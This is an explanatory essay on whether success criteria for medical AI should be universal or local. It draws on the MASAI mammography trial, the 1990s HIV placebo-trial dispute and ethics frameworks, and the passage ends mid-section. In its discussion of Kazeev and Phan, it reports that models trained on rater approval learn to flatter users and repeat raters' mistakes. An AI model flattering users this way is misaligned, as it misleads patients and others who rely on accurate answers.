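# Universal or context-dependent success criteria for AI in healthcare and other contested domains

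## What a success criterion for an AI system is, and where values enter it

A success criterion for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a stated condition that the system must meet, or a quantity that it must improve, to count as working well. A hospital might require that a program for reading X-rays miss no more tumours than a radiologist would, or that it shorten the wait for results. An evaluative standard is a set of such criteria, with their weights, thresholds and rules of use. Without a standard, test measurements can't establish whether an AI system works well.

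In healthcare and other fields where the people affected want different things, people disagree about what such a standard should contain. Some argue for universal standards, fixed before testing begins, that apply wherever a given kind of system is used. Others favour contextual criteria, whose content, weight or threshold depends on the setting, the task or the people affected. They expect to revise these criteria in discussion with public health bodies, patients and others. One possible compromise is a minimum standard that local agreements may add to but not lower.

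### One case: AI in breast screening

Screening mammography uses breast X-rays to find cancer early, mostly in women without symptoms. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each examination, which is called double reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022.

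In the AI group, a commercial program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored below 10; two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas. They still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

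The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported on the primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance as the basis for the trial's main conclusion. This was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. It was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than double reading by more than a set margin, here 20%.

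The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The interval also contains 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. The Lancet's press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless describes the difference as a 12% reduction.

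The researchers also measured secondary outcomes, most of which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The table lists them beside the primary outcome.

| What success could mean | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
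| More cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Fewer cancers missed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Fewer false recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Less of radiologists' time (number of readings) | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Less overdiagnosis | not an endpoint | not an endpoint |
| Fewer deaths from breast cancer | not an endpoint | not an endpoint |

A screening manager who cannot fill radiology posts may be satisfied with the 44% fall in readings as long as nothing else got worse. A woman who has had a false alarm may care most about the third row, where almost nothing changed. Someone who thinks screening exists to prevent deaths cannot yet judge the system. All three can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the system works, or how well.

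The hardest row to fill is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled a woman in her lifetime, so she undergoes treatment without benefit. Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, which early detection is meant to find, or cancers that would never have surfaced. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue), the kind most likely to stay harmless, but they found nine more of intermediate grade. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group.

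Experts interpret this evidence differently. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, interprets the small, invasive, node-negative tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or mortality as an endpoint and calls the effect on both unknown. Longer follow-up should narrow the factual part of this dispute. But even if researchers knew exactly how many women the program led doctors to treat needlessly, someone would still have to decide how many such cases are acceptable for each death avoided.

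MASAI is in one respect an easy case, because most of the measured outcomes favour AI support or come out level, so people with different priorities can reach the same verdict. With older software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, the verdict depended on which outcomes people prioritised. In MASAI's 2023 safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after programmes adopted such software, with no parallel rise in invasive cancers. The software was an improvement if judged by the number of cancers found, but false positives and costs also rose.

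### The steps at which values enter

A value judgement can enter a criterion at five steps, and people who notice it at one step can easily overlook it at the next.

The choice of outcome is the most visible of them. ScreenTrustMRI, another randomised trial that uses AI to score mammograms, offers an additional MRI scan to some women with a negative mammogram and a high score. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives the trial's primary endpoint as advanced breast cancer, which covers interval cancers and any tumour with an invasive part larger than 15 mm or with spread to the lymph nodes. A 20 mm invasive tumour that radiologists catch at a screening visit therefore counts as a failure in ScreenTrustMRI but as a cancer found in time in MASAI. Both definitions are defensible, and they reflect different views of what screening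 should do for the women who attend.

What people care about is often slow or hard to measure, so researchers measure a proxy. They use interval cancers as a proxy for suffering and death because these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. The number of cancers found is a weaker proxy. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. The researchers also used a proxy for radiologists' time saved. They counted readings and converted the interim count into 4.6 months of one radiologist's work by assuming 50 examinations an hour.

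A poor proxy can also shift benefits from one group to another. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes software that selected patients for extra care, using past medical spending to measure need. Black patients had used fewer services than equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated their need.

A threshold turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. The MASAI researchers were unusually open about how they set their 20% margin, which they chose by considering reading workload and interval cancers together. At the control group's rate, 20% is about 35 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The researchers treated an increase up to that size as compatible with success, given the work it would save. They can use statistics to calculate how many women they need to recruit to test a 20% margin, but not to determine whether 10% or 30% would have been fairer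 to those women.

Each reading also involves a decision threshold, the probability of disease above which acting (here, recalling the woman) is judged worthwhile. The threshold reflects how many false alarms one accepts for each case found. In MASAI's control group, there were about 2.9 false positives for each cancer found at screening, and in the AI group about 2.3. Programmes set this threshold at different levels. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which radiologists working with AI recalled 6.6% of women, about three times MASAI's 2.1%, although the Spanish women were older on average and the populations are not strictly comparable.

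When a success criterion includes more than one outcome, it also involves weights. Naming one outcome primary and the rest secondary is a crude way of weighting them. Researchers who grade chatbots' medical answers assign weights more explicitly, using rubrics (lists of weighted criteria). An outcome can also have zero weight without anyone saying so. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life.

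The last step is choosing which groups to compare. An average can hide a loss for some groups, and analysts can find it only if they recorded who belongs to those groups. Gommers and colleagues found that AI support raised sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and that the effect was consistent across ages and breast densities. The earlier analysis found a higher false-positive rate in the AI group from the age of 60 upwards. Nobody can say whether the results differed by ethnicity, though up to 35% of the population that the programme serves has an immigrant background. Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity, for privacy reasons, and this limited what anyone could learn about equal treatment.

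### What exactly is on trial

In 2023, McCradden, Joshi, the philosopher Alex John London and colleagues argued in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* that software alone is the wrong object to judge when evaluating an AI system. Their argument starts from drugs. Whether a drug heals, poisons or does nothing depends on the illness, the dose, the schedule and the patient. Clinical research finds out which combination works and then tests it. The paper calls the treatment, together with everything that governs its effect, the "intervention ensemble".

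For an AI model, the ensemble has six elements. Developers have to state the use case, meaning how the system will produce a benefit and for whom, and the task it performs, including how its output feeds into decisions. They need clinically meaningful performance thresholds and evidence of how the system performs in different subpopulations. They also have to specify the conditions outside which performance is likely to degrade, and plan how to monitor the system once it is in use. If any of these is missing, a model can be accurate and still help nobody. McCradden and colleagues cite a systematic review in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials were not shown to be better than standard care.

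MASAI fits this account well because it tested Transpara together with a rule for assigning each examination to one or two readers, an instruction to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and a requirement that anyone reading alone have more than two years' experience. The researchers showed radiologists the risk score in the hope that it would make them more alert with high-risk images and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones. The radiologists recalled fewer than 40% of the women the program placed in its top category, so they did not simply follow the score.

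*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial with a different arrangement, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and the software acted as an independent third reader that could send a case to a consensus conference. Two earlier prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found 4–5% more cancers with AI, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that both the software and the way radiologists worked with it may explain the gap. Because the studies differed in both, their results can't show how much each contributed. MASAI's own figure rose from 20% at the interim analysis to 29% at the end, perhaps because the radiologists were learning to work with the software.

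This account changes what a criterion should be about, but it leaves open whether the criterion should be the same everywhere. A result from experienced radiologists in Malmö may not carry over to a clinic with novices. This could mean that each clinic needs its own criteria, or that every clinic should have to show the same result with its own staff. McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated whether their framework improves the use of AI in practice.

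### Scope, timing and authority

Debates about success criteria often confuse three separate questions: whether a criterion applies everywhere or only in some settings (scope), whether people fix it beforehand or may revise it as they learn (timing), and who decides (authority). A universal criterion doesn't have to be fixed, nor a local one negotiable, though the words tend to suggest otherwise.

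Cancer staging is a universal standard that can be revised. The TNM system describes a tumour by its size (T), its spread to lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M), and doctors in different countries use it so that "stage 2" means the same thing to all of them. TNM is a classification rather than a success criterion, but any criterion of the form "fewer cancers at stage 2 or above" depends on it. The Union for International Cancer Control publishes the system in editions, and when a new edition changes a boundary, the change applies to everyone. The MASAI researchers used the eighth edition.

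MASAI's safety threshold was based on local data and fixed in advance. The existing screening programme in that part of Sweden found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. From this the researchers derived a worst case of 3 per 1,000, and their plan allowed them to halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell that low. A programme with older participants or longer gaps between screenings would have reason to choose another number. The Swedish threshold was still prespecified, meaning that it was fixed and published before anyone knew the results. At the interim analysis, the AI group's detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000, and the trial continued.

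Software updates complicate timing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the new version gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed. A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" can therefore have a different effect after an update, even if its wording stays the same.

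As for authority, two of the researchers, Kristina Lång and Aldana Rosso, conceived and designed the trial with input from two colleagues, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved it and waived written consent. Women could opt out, and 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening did. If a health ministry or a panel of patients had set the same floor of 3 per 1,000, it would have been just as local and fixed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Lång as saying that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, so the bodies that run screening are now making their own judgments about it.

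### Four terms from philosophy

Arguments about scope in particular draw on claims about the nature of value, and four terms recur.

Value monism is the view that there is only one basic value, such as well-being, and that everything else matters because it contributes to that one. For a monist, interval cancers, false alarms and radiologists' hours can in principle all be compared by how much they affect that value, though the comparison may be very hard to carry out.

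Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and can't be reduced to a single one. A pluralist may hold that saving lives, sparing women needless treatment and treating groups equally each matter in their own right. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* observes that even the widely shared aims of medicine, extending life and improving it, can conflict.

Relativism is the view that a value judgement is correct only relative to a culture or outlook. A pluralist, who believes in several basic values, can reject relativism and hold that those values apply to everyone. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* also rejects relativism, but still holds that the right use of AI depends on the facts of the case. For example, two screening programmes whose staff agree entirely about what matters might set different recall thresholds because one has a long waiting list for biopsies.

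Values are incommensurable when there is no common measure for weighing gains in one against losses in another. If privacy and equal treatment are incommensurable, Swedish clinics have no such measure for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Philosophers disagree about whether people can still compare options that involve incommensurable values and choose between them for good reasons.

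## The case for universal standards fixed in advance

Defenders of universal standards claim that some requirements hold wherever people use a given kind of system, and that testers should write these requirements down before they see any results. Few of them claim that everything good reduces to a single quantity, and a value pluralist can also want one standard for every hospital. Some defenders start from moral norms that they believe bind everyone, some from the injustice of many local norms, and some from the practical need to compare systems and hold their makers to account. These arguments are independent, and they support standards of different strengths.

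### Norms that bind everyone

The best-known defence of universal norms in medicine comes from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979. They hold that everyone committed to living morally shares a set of norms, the common morality. It includes rules against killing and causing suffering, and duties to tell the truth and keep promises. Religions, cultures and professions add their own rules, which can differ, but no group can exempt itself from the shared ones. Beauchamp and Childress organise medical ethics around four principles they find in the common morality: respect for autonomy (people's right to decide for themselves), non-maleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice.

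If Beauchamp and Childress are right, a program that deceives patients, or injures them for no benefit, fails everywhere, whatever a local committee has agreed. But they don't rank their four principles. Each one binds unless it conflicts with a weightier obligation in a particular case, and people have to specify it by adding detail about when and to whom it applies. The common morality requires the people running a breast-screening programme to consider both early detection and needless treatment, but it doesn't determine the recall rate.

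Surveys could in principle test whether all morally committed people share these norms, but researchers would first have to decide who counts as morally committed. If they count only people who accept the norms, they have settled the result beforehand.

Human rights offer a foundation that depends less on moral theory, because governments have already agreed to them. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose human rights as an explicit set of values for AI research, since people across cultures recognise them. In their view, researchers should start with the people a system might harm and the rights at stake before looking for faults in the software. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, similarly requires countries that join to keep the use of AI consistent with their human rights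 obligations.

It is easier to use rights to identify a wrong than to decide who must fix it. The software that underestimated Black patients' need for care is unacceptable under a right to equal treatment, but it is less clear who has to pay for a replacement. Benatar (2004), in *Rationally Defensible Standards for Research in Developing Countries*, likewise argues that people who make rights-based arguments in health research give too little attention to who bears the matching duties, and rely on states that are too poor to fulfil those duties.

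### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Universalists also distrust local standards because the people who set them often don't live with the results. Their main example in medicine is a dispute over HIV trials.

In 1994 a trial called ACTG 076 showed that zidovudine (AZT) could prevent most transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies. Women took the drug by mouth for a median of 14 weeks before birth and intravenously during labour, and the newborns, who were not breastfed, took it for six weeks. An expert panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) considered this regimen too expensive for developing countries and recommended testing a simpler one against a placebo. According to *Ethics in international health research* (2002), researchers soon started 18 trials of antiretroviral drugs around the world, 15 of them with a placebo group.

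In September 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American advocacy group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that researchers should have compared the shorter courses with the full one. Women in the host countries went without AZT because their governments couldn't afford it, and no doctor had judged them better off untreated.

Angell (1997), the journal's editor, agreed with them in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She argued from equipoise, the condition that researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only if they have no good reason to think one treatment is better. Once an effective treatment exists, the control group must therefore receive it. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, entitled every patient in a study to the "best proven" method. Angell warned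 that changing "best" to "local" would let sponsors carry out research on poor people that they could never carry out at home.

Angell compared the defence of the trials with the excuses for the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, researchers funded by the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis, and they continued after penicillin became widely available. Like the trials' defenders, they argued that the men would have gone untreated anyway. Angell also did not think that informed consent and a local ethics committee were enough protection, because researchers have far more knowledge and authority than the people they study, and committees vary in how well they defend patients.

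Varmus and Satcher (1997), who directed the two American agencies that sponsored many of the trials, defended them in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. They argued that a placebo group gives definitive answers about safety and effectiveness in the place where doctors will use the treatment. *It is not just about “the trial”* recounts that defenders also feared a comparison with the full regimen would lead health services to reject cheaper regimens that were less effective but still worth having. The AIDS researcher David Ho, writing in *Time*, called the Tuskegee comparison inflammatory. He wrote that African scientists had designed the trials for their own people, and that a Ugandan colleague, Edward Mbidde, had described the outside criticism as "ethical imperialism".

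The first result, in February 1998, showed that a short course cut transmission by 40 to 50 percent and cost $50, compared with $800 for the full course, according to The New York Review of Books. The full course had cut transmission by about two-thirds in ACTG 076. The short course was therefore a success compared with a placebo but less effective than the best known treatment, so the two sides were arguing about the success criterion as well as the treatment of the control group.

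The same choice arises when a clinic without a radiologist tries an AI program for reading X-rays. The program may be better than no reader but worse than the radiologist a richer district would have. A universalist worries that if "better than nothing" becomes the criterion for poor clinics, it will remain in use long after they can afford something better.

The argument continued after that result, and in 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a Thai study that gave AZT to all the pregnant women taking part. Public Citizen treated the study as vindication in *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials Could* (2000). The study shows that at least one team could get useful answers without a placebo, but it cannot show that clinics in poorer countries, where many women first arrive a few weeks or hours before labour, could have run the same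 trial.

International bodies also disagreed. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in 2000 and kept the requirement to offer the best current methods. Later guidelines from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain, a US advisory commission and the United Nations AIDS programme contradicted it, as *Microbicides Development Programme* describes. The dispute returned over a cervical screening trial in Mumbai that ran until 2015 with an unscreened control group. In *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016) objected that many studies had already confirmed that the screening method worked.

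*Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* distinguishes the care that people in a place actually receive from the standard that local health experts have agreed on and the community accepts. The universalist case is very strong against the first, because an African clinic went without AZT when it couldn't afford the drug, and nobody there had decided that patients shouldn't have it. The case is weaker against the second, because Ho was describing scientists who knew about the full regimen and judged that another trial would help their patients more. Angell could still answer that the women given placebos had little say in that judgement.

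### Double standards and different standards

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin makes a general argument for universal standards. In *Double Standards in Medical Research in Developing Countries* (2004), she concludes that it is unacceptable to lower ethical standards when research moves to a poorer country. Local agreement does not settle the matter for her because people in a weak bargaining position may accept terms that fail to compensate them adequately, which is how Teira (2006) summarises her account of exploitation in a review of the book. A trial may be their only chance of getting a new drug, so their consent is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

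Macklin accepts that standards can legitimately differ. In her chapter *Striving for a single standard*, she quotes an African bioethicist who says that different standards are inevitable but double standards can never be justified, and she sets out to distinguish the two. An American colleague had proposed that researchers everywhere should obtain informed consent, keep risks reasonable and minimise them, while the design of a study could vary. This attractive proposal doesn't resolve the HIV case, where people disagreed about whether a placebo group is a matter of design or a breach of principle.

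In his review of the book, Benatar reports that Macklin could not find a satisfactory example of a legitimate different standard, and he offers the HIV trials as one. Many of the women arrived too late in pregnancy for the full regimen, were anaemic and malnourished, and could not avoid breastfeeding, so researchers had a different question to answer. His other example demands more of researchers in poor countries. Researchers in ACTG 076 did not have to treat participants for malaria or tuberculosis, because local health services would do so. Where no such services exist, he argues, researchers must provide the treatment themselves.

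Smith (2016), another critic, points out that Macklin makes an exception when equal care would require building a cardiac intensive care unit. So even a firm opponent of double standards at some point lets cost and feasibility affect what participants are owed. Her principle is universal, but applying it takes local knowledge and a judgement about how much expense is too much. An AI standard with the same structure might require every hospital to have a safe fallback when a program fails, but let the form of that fallback depend on the staff available.

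### The need for a common measure

A more practical argument is that shared criteria make results comparable. Suppose two hospitals test breast-screening programs from different companies. One judges success by MASAI's primary endpoint and the other by ScreenTrustMRI's, which classes some of the same tumours differently. A third hospital cannot use their results to decide which program to buy. If every customer negotiates its own criteria, a company can advertise the places where its product passed, and a regulator has no agreed result to hold it to. Fixing the criteria beforehand also makes it harder for researchers to report a study using outcomes other than the prespecified ones without saying so, a practice called outcome switching.

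Teira describes a similar problem in drug research. Western regulators insisted on evidence from randomised trials, so companies used that method wherever they worked. Regulators did not insist on ethical oversight as uniformly, so companies had a reason to run trials in countries where weak review boards kept costs down.

But hospitals could all report interval cancers, false recalls and readings in one agreed way and still set their own limits. The need for comparison therefore supports universal definitions and reporting. A universal threshold needs some further reason, such as the fear that poor districts will be left with a lower one.

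### Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, try to say what a universal standard for AI should contain. Their position paper, written for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports no experiments of its own. It discusses AI models in general and objects to training them on aggregated human preferences. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train it to give the kind they like. Raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, so models learn to flatter. If the raters in some place share a mistake, a model trained to please them will repeat it.

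Kazeev and Phan propose a "non-negotiable floor", a minimum standard with four parts. Competence means understanding a situation well enough to solve the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy means being right about the world. Honesty means not presenting as true what the system's own internal probabilities indicate is false, and not misleading by distorting its confidence or strategically leaving things out. Lawfulness mostly means not helping people get around rules that should apply predictably to everyone, for example by fabricating evidence or arranging bribes. It does not require obeying every statute.

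Kazeev and Phan give the four parts different roles, taken from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option within fixed limits. Competence is the objective to maximise, while accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that limit which answers a system may choose. In a weighted score, a large enough gain in competence could make up for a lie, but a constraint rules out any answer that contains one. If no useful answer satisfies all the constraints, the system should refuse.

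Patients may stick to a treatment more faithfully if they overestimate how well it works, so an AI system judged only on health outcomes could learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan forbid this even when it would make patients healthier, but they allow the system to do what an honest clinician does, such as choosing what to emphasise and when to raise it.

In practice their limits are a little less strict. They would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial, and they describe the strictness of enforcement as a compromise with what institutions will tolerate, to be tightened over time. The minimum standard would apply universally, but they want to publish it in versions and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

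Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism above the minimum. Systems should, they argue, adapt to local language and conventions, and to genuine value trade-offs in which no external benchmark proves one side right. They reject adapting to local values that violate the minimum, such as a tolerance for bribery. Some of their evidence that such values are widespread is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can agree with that and still deplore it. Their figure on child-rearing is stronger evidence, since about 30% of adults worldwide say that physical punishment is necessary.

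Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated. Kazeev and Phan's main objection, which follows from their distrust of local values, is that negotiation may endorse values that violate the minimum if some of the parties hold them. The warning is fair, but they don't describe an actual negotiation that went wrong in this way. It matters most where a majority might agree to neglect an unpopular group of patients, and much less in disputes like the one over breast screening, where a radiology manager and a patient may disagree about false alarms without either holding values that violate the minimum.

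Kazeev and Phan want clinical recommendations to be judged by outcomes registered in advance, not by how satisfied raters are. They also concede, importantly for healthcare, that somebody must first choose the outcome, and that this choice is a legitimate value trade-off where the goal itself is contested. Their minimum standard does not specify which outcome to choose.

MASAI shows how much this leaves open. Accuracy and honesty would rule out presenting the 12% difference in interval cancers as an established reduction, and competence would rule out a proxy that fails to track the outcome people care about. But people can disagree about whether fewer missed cancers matter more than fewer needless treatments without being inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. The proposal also doesn't settle the 20% safety margin, the recall threshold or the weight given to radiologists' time. Kazeev and Phan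 ask auditors to check that systems stay above the minimum for every demographic group, but fairness is not one of the four parts, so a program that helps everyone a little and one group much more could pass. Their proposal sets rules for how people may argue about a medical AI system and excludes some bad ones, but it leaves most of the dispute over what counts as success to pluralism.

Another objection to the four-part standard is that it is a product of Western Enlightenment thought. Its proponents grant that any defence of the standard comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than popular approval: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the system's own internal model, and lawfulness against how predictably people apply the rules. The reply works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because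 someone must choose a goal before there is an outcome to check against.

### Whether ethics guidelines already agree

Kazeev and Phan say that cultures and governance frameworks already broadly accept their goals. If so, a universal standard would only record an existing agreement. The classic study of this question, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. Most came from richer countries. The study was published before chatbots became common and governments had passed much AI law.

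*FUTURE-AI* (2025), published in the BMJ by Lekadir and colleagues, is a more recent agreement and closer to medical practice. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries worked on the guideline, using repeated rounds of feedback to reach consensus. It has six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 concrete practices. For instance, the guideline recommends that developers identify possible sources of bias early, test a tool on data from outside the place where they built it, and plan for regular audits.

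FUTURE-AI is good evidence that experts from many countries can agree on what developers should check. By its definition of universality, a tool should work beyond the setting where it was built, and developers should define the intended settings and show that the tool is clinically valid locally. This universal standard therefore requires local evidence. It does not set one pass mark for sensitivity or one measure of fairness for every tool, the points on which people with different priorities would be most likely to disagree.

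In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher of technology Brent Mittelstadt had already warned against reading too much into such agreement, because people can endorse a word such as "fairness" while holding incompatible political and moral views about what fairness requires. For example, one person may call a diagnostic program fair if it misses the same share of cancers in every group, another if it causes the same share of false alarms, and a third if a positive result means the same chance of disease for everyone. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy all three. Mittelstadt adds that AI developers largely lack the shared aim, long professional history and legal accountability that help doctors turn principles into practice.

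Universalists can answer that general words gain specific meaning through use. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) draws on legal theories in which a democratic authority issues general rules and people give them specific meaning by applying them to cases over time. People can come to agree on what a rule requires in practice while still disagreeing about the values behind it. For example, a regulator might decide that one program's pattern of missed cancers is unfair, explain why, and treat later programs the same way. Caputo proposes this as a way to make AI alignment more pluralist, but it also supports the universalist case by showing how a rule that starts out vague can still bind everyone.

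However, a standard whose meaning is worked out case by case needs someone with the authority to decide the cases, and a developer whose product is judged early cannot know in full what the standard requires. Although such a standard can be universal from the start, part of its content cannot be fixed in advance.

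## The case for local criteria revised with those affected

If people have to work out case by case what a general standard requires, they could also start from the cases. Defenders of contextual criteria think the people who use an AI system and the people it affects should state what they need from it, test whether it meets those needs, and revise the criteria as they learn. Several arguments lead to this view, but they don't all support the same degree of local control.

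### Norms that a practice already has

One argument comes from the study of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that each social context has its own norms about who may pass on what information, so people don't simply sort information into public and private. A patient may expect her doctor to discuss her depression with a psychiatrist but not with her employer. People developed these norms over time to protect one another and keep each context's activity going. Nissenbaum calls respect for them contextual integrity. A technology that breaks them is suspect, but its defenders can justify it by showing that the new practice serves the purposes of the context better.

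Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, extends this idea from information to everything a field has learned about working well, including its best practices, methods and standards of evidence. He criticizes developers and many ethicists for treating AI as morally new and in need of new principles, when the fields that use it already have their own. On his account, a chatbot that offers therapy is part of mental health care, so its makers must follow that field's norms. Some companies have instead shared what users told such chatbots for use in targeted marketing.

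Mussgnug's second example is diagnosis. Psychiatrists rule out possible conditions one by one before settling on a diagnosis, and they weigh the potential good of an early diagnosis against the harm of a wrong label. A program that detects depression from a person's posts or tone of voice skips these steps. Criteria drawn from psychiatry would therefore cover more than how often the program is right. They might include whether it overlooks other possible conditions, or makes people so sure of a self-diagnosis that they see a doctor only to confirm it. Mussgnug adds that machine learning lacks the awareness that responsible diagnosis requires. The criteria would still apply if later systems proved him wrong.

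Outside medicine, researchers train models on satellite images and mobile phone data to estimate poverty cheaply. Economists who measure poverty by older methods try to justify their choice of measure and check that it is valid. Mussgnug says machine-learning researchers commonly do neither, and he cites studies in which their models missed short-term changes and underestimated extreme poverty. If the measure is flawed, aid guided by a model's predictions can go to the wrong places even when the model predicts that measure accurately.

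A context in this sense is a kind of activity, which may be the same in many places. Therapists everywhere could have a duty to keep what patients tell them confidential, and some of the norms Mussgnug cites, such as the Nuremberg Code on research with human subjects, are universal. His argument counts against a single standard for all AI but is compatible with one for all psychiatric AI. It also gives patients only a small part in setting criteria, because professionals developed most of the norms he wants to preserve.

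Mussgnug accepts that established norms can be bad. He asks only for a presumption in their favour, which good reasons can overcome. The MASAI researchers treated double reading in a similar way when they tested whether a programme with far fewer readings still served its purpose.

### What "quality" means in a particular service

*Defining What is Good* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2019) makes a bolder claim about healthcare in general, that "quality" has no single correct definition. It distinguishes three kinds of plurality. Quality is constitutively plural because it has several parts, such as safety and timeliness, none of which reduces to another. It is competitively plural because different definitions suit different purposes. It is operationally plural because people who share a definition can have good reasons to measure it differently.

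The US Institute of Medicine describes good care as safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable. NHS Improvement, a British oversight body, used four terms (safe, effective, caring and responsive) and assessed finances separately. A scheduling program that saves money and changes nothing else would improve quality by the American definition but not by the British one. Mitchell and colleagues don't think either body made a mistake, since each chose its definition for a purpose.

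Applying a definition means deciding how much each part counts, what would indicate success, how to measure it and where to get the data. For timeliness in an emergency department, the indicator might be reasonable waiting times, measured by the share of patients admitted, discharged or transferred within four hours, with data from patient records. Safety requires different indicators in a hospice than in a maternity ward.

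Mitchell and colleagues are replying to Mary Dixon-Woods and Graham Martin, who want health services to coordinate their improvement work because separate teams waste effort on the same problems. Mitchell and colleagues agree that teams need shared definitions when they want to compare services or learn from one another. But the parts of a definition depend on one another, so a clinic that gives one part more weight has to give the others less. A shared definition stops the clinic from changing these weights. Standardising therefore always has a drawback, and whoever proposes it should show that the benefit is greater.

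They overstate that drawback when they suggest that two safety assessments may not be comparable unless both teams share a whole definition of quality. Hospitals can count false recalls the same way without agreeing on how much those recalls matter.

Not every definition is legitimate, because calling a service good doesn't make it good. Mitchell and colleagues would look at whether the people who wrote a definition had good reasons for their priorities and whether patients, staff and the public agree with it. They leave the procedure mostly open and expect it to vary too, with wider consultation when more is at stake.

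### What clerks and patients know

Experts may also choose poor criteria because they don't know how a system will affect people. For *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) followed the design of an AI system for scheduling operating rooms at a Canadian hospital. They attended 23 meetings and spent 82 hours with the clerks who drew up the schedules. Surgeons and project sponsors shaped the design, while clerks and nurses took no part in it.

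The clerks checked whether patients were ready for surgery, allowed for surgeons who tended to overrun, and knew which cancellations would disrupt a patient's long journey or childcare arrangements. The surgeons described scheduling as applying rules they had already set, which left out much of this work.

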